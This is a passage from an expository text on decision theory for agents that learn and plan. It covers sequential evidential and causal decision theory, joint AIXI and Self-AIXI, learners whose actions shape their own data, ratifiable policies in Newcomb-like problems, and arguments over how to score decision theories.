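So far, each model has conditioned on actions it has already taken. An agent that plans ahead must also decide whether its future actions count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to a sequence of decisions, but only one way to extend CDT. Write h for the history of past actions and observations, a for the next action and π for the agent's plan for everything after it. To predict the next observation, the three theories weight the hidden states as follows:

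- Action-evidential theory uses P(s | h, a), which counts only the next action as new evidence.
- Policy-evidential theory uses P(s | h, a, π), which also counts what the agent plans to do later.
- Sequential CDT uses P(s | h), which does not count the next action or any later one.

There is only one causal version because intervening on a future action provides no evidence about anything that happens before that action. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole plan gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone.

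They compare the theories in a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents have the parasite, which costs 10 unless a doctor treats it. Seeing the doctor costs 4 and removes the parasite. Agents who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Of 1,000 agents who skip the doctor:

| | No kitten | Pet the kitten | Leave the kitten alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the parasite | 400 | 80 | 20 |
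| Without the parasite | 0 | 100 | 400 |

The agent first works out what it would do if it met a kitten. Of the 180 agents who pet the kitten, 80 have the parasite, compared with 20 of the 420 who leave it alone. Under both evidential theories, petting is therefore worth −3.44 and leaving the kitten alone −0.48. Sequential CDT instead uses the infection rate among all 600 agents who meet a kitten, which is one in six, so petting is worth −0.67 and leaving the kitten alone −1.67.

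The agent can now decide whether to see the doctor:

| | See the doctor | Skip the doctor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4 | −4.29 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −4 | −3.55 | No doctor |
| Sequential CDT | −4 | −4.40 | Doctor |

The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave kittens alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. If the plan is unrelated to whether it has the parasite, the agent will lose 5 on average, while the doctor costs 4.

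The figure of −3.55 depends on an odd detail of the formal model, which gives an empty second choice to the 400 agents who fall ill without meeting a kitten. Half of them happen to choose differently from the plan, so conditioning on the plan removes these 200 sick agents along with the 180 agents who pet the kitten. If it removed only the 180, as it should, 820 agents would remain, of whom 420 have the parasite. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor after all.

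The informal argument is stronger if a plan means a disposition that agents have even if they never meet a kitten. Only 20% of agents disposed to leave kittens alone have the parasite, so skipping the doctor would be worth −2 given that disposition. Everitt and colleagues describe the case this way, but their formula conditions on what agents do rather than on what they would do.

An agent also has to plan consistently over time, so that it will still want to follow its plan when the time comes. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the plan to look and then take only the opaque box, whatever it contains, has a policy-evidential value of $990,000 but an action-evidential value of $500,000. Neither a policy-evidential nor an action-evidential agent could keep to this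 plan, because either would take both boxes after seeing inside the opaque one.

### When past actions are evidence

All three theories treat the agent's past actions, included in h, as evidence about the hidden state. Even a sequential CDT agent does so once it has acted. In the one-step toxoplasmosis problem, 80% of agents with the parasite pet a kitten, as do 20% of agents without it. While deciding whether to pet the kitten, a CDT agent assigns a 50% probability to having the parasite. After petting it, the agent assigns 80%. It would then accept a doctor's offer to remove the parasite for 6, although it would have refused the same offer before petting the kitten.

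This is sensible if the parasite influences the agent. A person who finds herself petting every cat in the street then has some evidence that she is infected. If the agent is a program and the parasite can't affect its code, the same update is self-delusion, and past actions should be treated as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that the hidden state may influence the agent, because they want to model agents that are part of the world they act in.

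As in one-step problems, CDT needs information that the histories don't contain. Everitt and colleagues show that sequential CDT depends on how the modeler divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance in the environment, while the two evidential theories do not. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making this division.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it serves as an ideal for studying how a very capable learner would behave. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. A hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts (the observations and rewards the agent receives),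 not by predicting the agent's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence with a common explanation. This is a natural way to represent an agent that is itself part of the world. Write ν for a hypothesis about the whole sequence. Before predicting the next percept, joint AIXI weights each hypothesis by

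weight of ν ∝ prior weight of ν · ν(h, a)

Here ν(h, a) is the probability the hypothesis assigns to the entire history, including the agent's own actions. Each action therefore shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a high probability, as in the box game. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

Their negative result uses a simple environment in which every percept repeats the agent's last action, a zero or a one. They prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero as the run gets longer. The probability that ordinary AIXI's model gives to the correct percepts stays above some positive level, because one of its hypotheses is the true environment and the actions can't reduce that hypothesis's weight.

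The result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions and that no computer program could generate the sequence the adversary needs. The model's probabilities also need not add up to one, because some of its hypothetical programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because joint AIXI's method of choosing actions is too complex to be among its hypotheses. They don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by following its own policy.

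The positive result removes the second assumption. If one rescales the model's probabilities at each step to sum to one, its probability for the correct next percept approaches one in a deterministic environment, even against an adversary. So an agent that treats its actions as evidence can still learn what follows them in this setting. But the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and it doesn't cover environments with randomness, such as the five-armed slot machine. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to them, although this remains an open problem.

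An agent can also model its own actions without using them as evidence about the environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which keeps one set of hypotheses about its own policy and another about the environment. It updates the weights in the first set from its actions and those in the second from its percepts. Learning to predict itself lets it plan only one step ahead instead of searching through every possible future. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance approaches that of AIXI if its own policy is among its hypotheses and it meets a condition on how it values actions it would not normally take. They expect this condition to hold outside unusual cases but have not proved it.

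This separation prevents self-delusion about the environment by assuming from the start that policy and environment are independent. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this assumption makes Self-AIXI less general than joint AIXI. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the contents of the opaque box depend on what kind of agent is choosing, but an agent that assumes independence can't learn about the box from its own choice.

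## What happens once the learner acts on its estimates

An agent that acts repeatedly adds to its own data. Suppose a program learns from the smoking log and then decides whether each new person smokes, and everyone complies. As before, 20% of people have the lesion, and the program can't observe it. The log averages are −17.5 for smoking and −7.65 for refraining, so the program has everyone refrain.

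### The program's own rows

Of the new people, 14% get cancer, so they average −14 instead of the estimated −7.65. As their rows accumulate, the estimate for refraining falls toward −14, but it stays above −17.5, the estimate for smoking. Nobody smokes any more, so overlap has failed and no new row can change that estimate. The program will go on choosing refraining, losing 10 points per person, however many rows are added.

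A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to correct overestimates, because it takes the overvalued actions and gets data on their results, but it does not correct underestimates of actions it avoids. Correcting an overestimate sometimes leads it to try an undervalued action. If smoking were worth 15 instead of 10, its average in the log would be −12.5, and the program would still start by having everyone refrain. After about 2,200 people, the estimate for refraining would drop below −12.5. The program would then switch to smoking, and because the new smokers would average 1, it would stay with smoking. This switch happens only if smoking is worth more than 13.5.

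With the original payoffs, suppose the program takes the action with the lower estimate in a random 10% of cases. The random draw has nothing to do with the lesion, so the new smokers include the usual 20% who have it. Their cancer rate is therefore 14%, and their average payoff is −4. Among the first 1,000 new people, about 100 smoke and 900 refrain. The smokers average 10 points more than those who refrain, with a standard error of about 3.7, so the new rows alone are fairly good evidence that smoking has the higher payoff.

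A program that averages the new rows together with the old ones takes longer to change its mind. These are its estimates if chance plays no part:

| New people so far | Smoking, all rows | Refraining, all rows | Smoking, new rows | Refraining, new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −17.50 | −7.65 | none | none |
| 1,000 | −14.29 | −11.27 | −4 | −14 |
| 2,000 | −12.31 | −12.26 | −4 | −14 |
| 3,000 | −7.08 | −12.34 | −4 | −14 |

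After k new smokers, the estimate for smoking is

[320 · (−17.5) + k · (−4)] / (320 + k)

The 320 old smokers keep their full weight, and the program gains new smokers slowly because it still estimates that smoking is worse. It switches after about 2,020 people, of whom only 202 have smoked. With ten times as many old rows in the log, the switch would take ten times as long.

One remedy is to add a column that records whether the program or the person chose the action. This column is the intervention node F, and the program can average only the rows where F was not idle. Another remedy is a constant learning rate, which gradually discounts old data. If each new row moves the estimate for its action 1% of the way toward that row's outcome, the program switches after roughly 330 people, but its estimate for smoking keeps fluctuating by about 2.5 points indefinitely.

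The confounding is removed because the program's choice doesn't depend on the lesion, not because the choice is random. If the program had everyone smoke, 14% would also get cancer. Random draws are useful because they keep both actions in the data. The confounding could return if people were free to ignore the program, since those with the lesion would be more likely to smoke against its advice. The program would then have to group people by what it advised instead of by what they did.

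### When the environment responds to the policy

Smoking is worth −4 however often the program chooses it, but in Newcomb's problem the value of an action can depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Bell and colleagues model problems like this as "Newcomblike decision processes", in which payoffs and transitions may depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the state and the action.

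Suppose an experimenter has a self-driving car choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which style it is using. The careful days will probably have fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys. If a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut these cars off. Journeys will take longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

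For Newcomb's problem, Bell and colleagues use small payoffs and a predictor that knows only the agent's probability p of taking one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box pays 10 and an empty one 0, and taking both boxes adds 5 either way. The values are:

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
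| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes is better by 5. Yet the average payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. A learner that compares the two actions under its current policy will shift toward taking both boxes, lowering its average payoff from 10 to 5.

Randomizing removes only the link between the action drawn and the box. The policy still influences the predictor, and the learner can detect this influence only by changing the policy. One-boxing yields 9 on average when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.1, whereas smoking yields −4 at any frequency. A learner could test for such dependence by alternating between policies and comparing the rewards that follow the same action.

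Old rows can also make one-boxing look better than two-boxing. Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds with p at 0.9 and 100 rounds with p at 0.1, then averages the rewards for each action across all 200 rounds. Its one-box rounds average 8.2 and its two-box rounds 6.8, although taking both boxes was better by 5 under each policy. This is Simpson's paradox again, with the policy as the hidden cause, but this time the action that makes for the better policy has the higher pooled average. If the learner then settles at p = 0.9, new two-box rounds will average 14 and eventually raise the two-box estimate above the one-box estimate.

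### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove that this outcome holds generally. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected payoff available, given that the agent is following that policy. The idea comes from Jeffrey's ratificationism, with the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. In the Newcomb table, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

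Their main theorem concerns learners that estimate a value for each action, as Q-learning does. It assumes that the learner's choices become greedy over time and that, if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, the policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one. If some other action were better under the final policy, accurate estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from that policy. Q-learning and two related methods meet the accuracy condition if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

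A learner that stops exploring meets a weaker condition. All the actions it still takes must have equal values, but an action it has abandoned could be better. Any policy that always takes the same action is therefore "weakly ratifiable", including one-boxing and the smoking program's policy of having everyone refrain. Without exploration, the smoking program keeps losing 10 points per person. In Newcomb's problem, not exploring can benefit a learner that happens to have settled on one box, because it doesn't discover that taking both boxes pays more immediately.

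Every continuous problem of this kind has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus without the small downside to Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best policy, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action with the higher estimate, apart from occasional random exploration, never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on this policy.

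A softmax learner can randomize between actions because the probability that it chooses an action rises smoothly with that action's estimated value. Over time, it increasingly favors the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested such a learner on a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and this is again the only ratifiable policy. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs per setting, the learner reliably found this policy if it shifted toward the highest estimate slowly enough.

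Slowness doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which learners near the only ratifiable policy move away from it, and proved that a broad class of learners, including softmax ones, almost surely never converges there. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors when the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In five runs of this game, a mostly greedy learner kept switching between rock, paper and scissors in longer and longer cycles, but Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues forever.

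These theorems seem to contradict Oesterheld's claim that doing what has worked well leads to EDT, and so to one-boxing, but they concern a different kind of learner. Bell and colleagues explain that in Oesterheld's setup, as in most earlier work, the learner assigns a value directly to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy, while their own learners choose a policy but assign values to single actions.

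A learner that estimated the average payoff of each policy would recover the last column of the Newcomb table and choose one box. Bell and colleagues say this approach could avoid the failures in principle, but they doubt it is practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans with pessimistic expected payoffs. Evaluating policies this way is difficult because the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of states, and the predictor may need time to notice each change of policy. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, so ordinary action values may remain useful for much of what an agent does.

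### Scoring a decision theory by its results

A policy's average payoff depends on what the policy causes, including any reaction to it. Sjölander similarly ranks decision theories by E[U(d)], the average utility if everyone had to follow theory d. He rejects scoring EDT by conditional values and CDT by interventional ones, because a fair comparison needs one measure for both, and because those values rank acts rather than the theories that select them.

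His proof that CDT scores at least as well as EDT assumes that the agents have correct models of the averages they use, and that a theory affects utility only through the act it selects. With correct models of the same population, all agents who follow the same theory choose the same act. By the second assumption, a theory's score is then the average utility when everyone performs that act. CDT selects the act for which this average is highest, so no theory that selects one act for everyone can score higher. The result is correct, but it nearly restates what CDT maximizes. Anyone who thinks the score should depend on more than the acts will dispute the second assumption.

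The first assumption also has an odd consequence for EDT. In the smoking log, an EDT agent's correct model gives −7.65 for refraining. Once a policy-maker imposes EDT on everyone, everyone refrains and the average is −14, with no smokers for comparison. The model is correct only for the population before the policy-maker intervened. The smoking program had the same problem when it was deployed. Sjölander sees a "touch of circularity" in assuming correct conditional averages, since they depend on acts the agents haven't chosen yet. He answers that the agent's model comes first and helps cause the acts.

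Under the same assumptions, personal decision theory, in which each agent maximizes her own utility, does at least as well as any other theory. But the assumption of correct models is much stronger here, because each agent has to know exactly how each act would turn out for her. A CDT agent with that knowledge would condition on it and choose the same act. The theorem therefore shows the value of better information more than that of a different rule.

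The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. Let x be the small sum in the transparent box and z the large sum. The score of a theory d is

E[U(d)] = x · P(agent takes both boxes under d) + z · P(predictor expects one box under d)

CDT and personal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Write Δ for the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. CDT gains x from the transparent box and loses Δ · z from the opaque one, so it wins if

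Δ < x/z

With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1 million, x/z is 0.001, so CDT loses even if the change of theory shifts the prediction by only one percentage point.

EDT recommends one box if the predictor expects two boxes more often from people who take both than from people who take one, by more than the same threshold, x/z. This difference is a correlation in the log, whereas Δ is the effect of an intervention. Suppose a predictor relies only on age and schooling and is right 80% of the time. The difference in the log is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so EDT recommends one box. But making people follow another theory would not change their age or schooling, so Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If the predictor could read people's reasoning, Δ might be close to one, and EDT would win by almost $999,000.

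### Predictors that sort and predictors that simulate

Neal argues that a predictor available today would sort people into categories by facts such as age, schooling, height, birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It would base each prediction on the share of one-boxers in the person's category. To learn these shares, its operators would have to persuade a sample of people that they were already facing a reliable predictor. This would be expensive and dishonest, but it would not require new technology.

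In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that guesses the more common choice in each category would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By sometimes randomizing its predictions, it can reach 77% accuracy for both. At that accuracy, EDT values one box at $770,000 and both boxes at $231,000. These values wouldn't hold if the chooser knew her own category and what the predictor does with it, because she would then learn nothing more about the box from her choice, much as in the tickle defense.

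Neal thinks she should take both boxes. Whatever links her choice to the prediction, perhaps her upbringing or the books she has read, is a common cause, like the lesion. If she knew the details, she would see that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. This is true whatever the details are, so she should take both without knowing them. Ahmed rejects this last step in a passage that Neal quotes, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the details. Different acts can therefore be rational before and after she learns them.

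A predictor that is right 99.99% of the time is another matter. Neal argues that it would have to simulate each chooser's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would itself be conscious. A person deliberating about the boxes then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. With equal probabilities, the causal advantage of one box is

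½ · $1,000,000 − ½ · $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore agrees with EDT and recommends one box, as long as she gives at least a 0.1% probability, with these sums, to being the simulation. The conclusion also requires the simulated person to care about the original's money. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose she wouldn't, but allows that CDT would recommend both boxes if she didn't.

The best policy may be a mixture, in which the agent chooses at random between taking one box and taking both. If the predictor runs three simulations of the agent and predicts the majority choice, the agent can very occasionally take both boxes with little risk that the opaque one will be empty. Neal calculates that the best probability of one-boxing is about 99.983%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Sjölander shows more generally that if the prediction responds gradually to the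 agent's probability of taking both boxes, the best mixture is where the rate of response equals x/z, the amount in the transparent box divided by the amount the opaque box may hold.

Neal limits his conclusions to decisions made by humans. Someone could copy a program running on an ordinary computer, along with its artificial surroundings, and predict its choice perfectly. He leaves open whether such a program should make the same decision as a person.

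### Whose winnings to compare

Evidentialists have an argument for one-boxing called "Why ain'cha rich?". One-boxers leave with more money on average, everyone can see this in advance, and the chooser wants money. As Neal reports, Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price argued in 2012 that one-boxing has the better average return. If the predictor is 95% accurate, as they assume, one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000.

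Causalists answer that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever she saw. The two-boxers are poorer because most of them faced an empty opaque box, and one-boxing would not have filled it.

The argument from average winnings also applies to the smoking log, where people who refrain average −7.65 and smokers average −17.5. Ahmed nonetheless agrees that one should smoke in the lesion case, because of the tickle defense. Evidentialists therefore need averages specifically for people who share all of the chooser's evidence, and they have to argue that Newcomb's problem provides them.

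Neal tests the argument with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. People know that 80% of the population would choose the same way, but not which way. Someone who considers herself typical should be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does, so under EDT she should take one box.

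Suppose there are two such populations of equal size, one in which 80% take one box and one in which 80% take both. In the first, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. In the second, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Across both populations, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers within each population, but they average less overall because most of them are in the population where the boxes are empty. Neal takes this to show that the argument from winnings fails here. An evidentialist can reply that the chooser doesn't know which population she is in, so the overall averages are the ones that match her evidence.

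Each side has its arithmetic right but holds different things fixed. In the standard problem, suppose that half of all people take one box and the predictor is right 95% of the time:

| What is compared | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| People in the log who chose differently | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| One person whose box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One person whose box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
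| Everyone made to choose alike, predictions unchanged | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Everyone made to choose alike, predictions adapt and stay 95% accurate | $950,000 | $51,000 |

Ahmed holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the contents of the box vary with the choice, while the friend behind the box holds the contents fixed. Sjölander holds fixed only what a change of theory would not affect, so his measure can favor either side depending on how the predictor works.

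In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) proposes to settle such disputes by adopting whichever theory best maximizes expected utility. He has the theories compete in a simulated population. But whoever designs such a contest must first decide how the contents of the boxes change as a theory spreads, and that decision can determine the winner.

Research on bandit problems usually assumes that the options a learner did not take also have payoffs, and measures the learner's regret against those payoffs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) defines only the reward that the agent actually obtained. This removes the complaint that a one-boxer could have had $1,000 more, which causalists consider central to their case.

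A log of past games can't resolve the disagreement either, because the casino's records would show $950,000 and $51,000 whether its predictor used people's schooling or their reasoning. Those two predictors would make very different predictions if everyone began to take one box.
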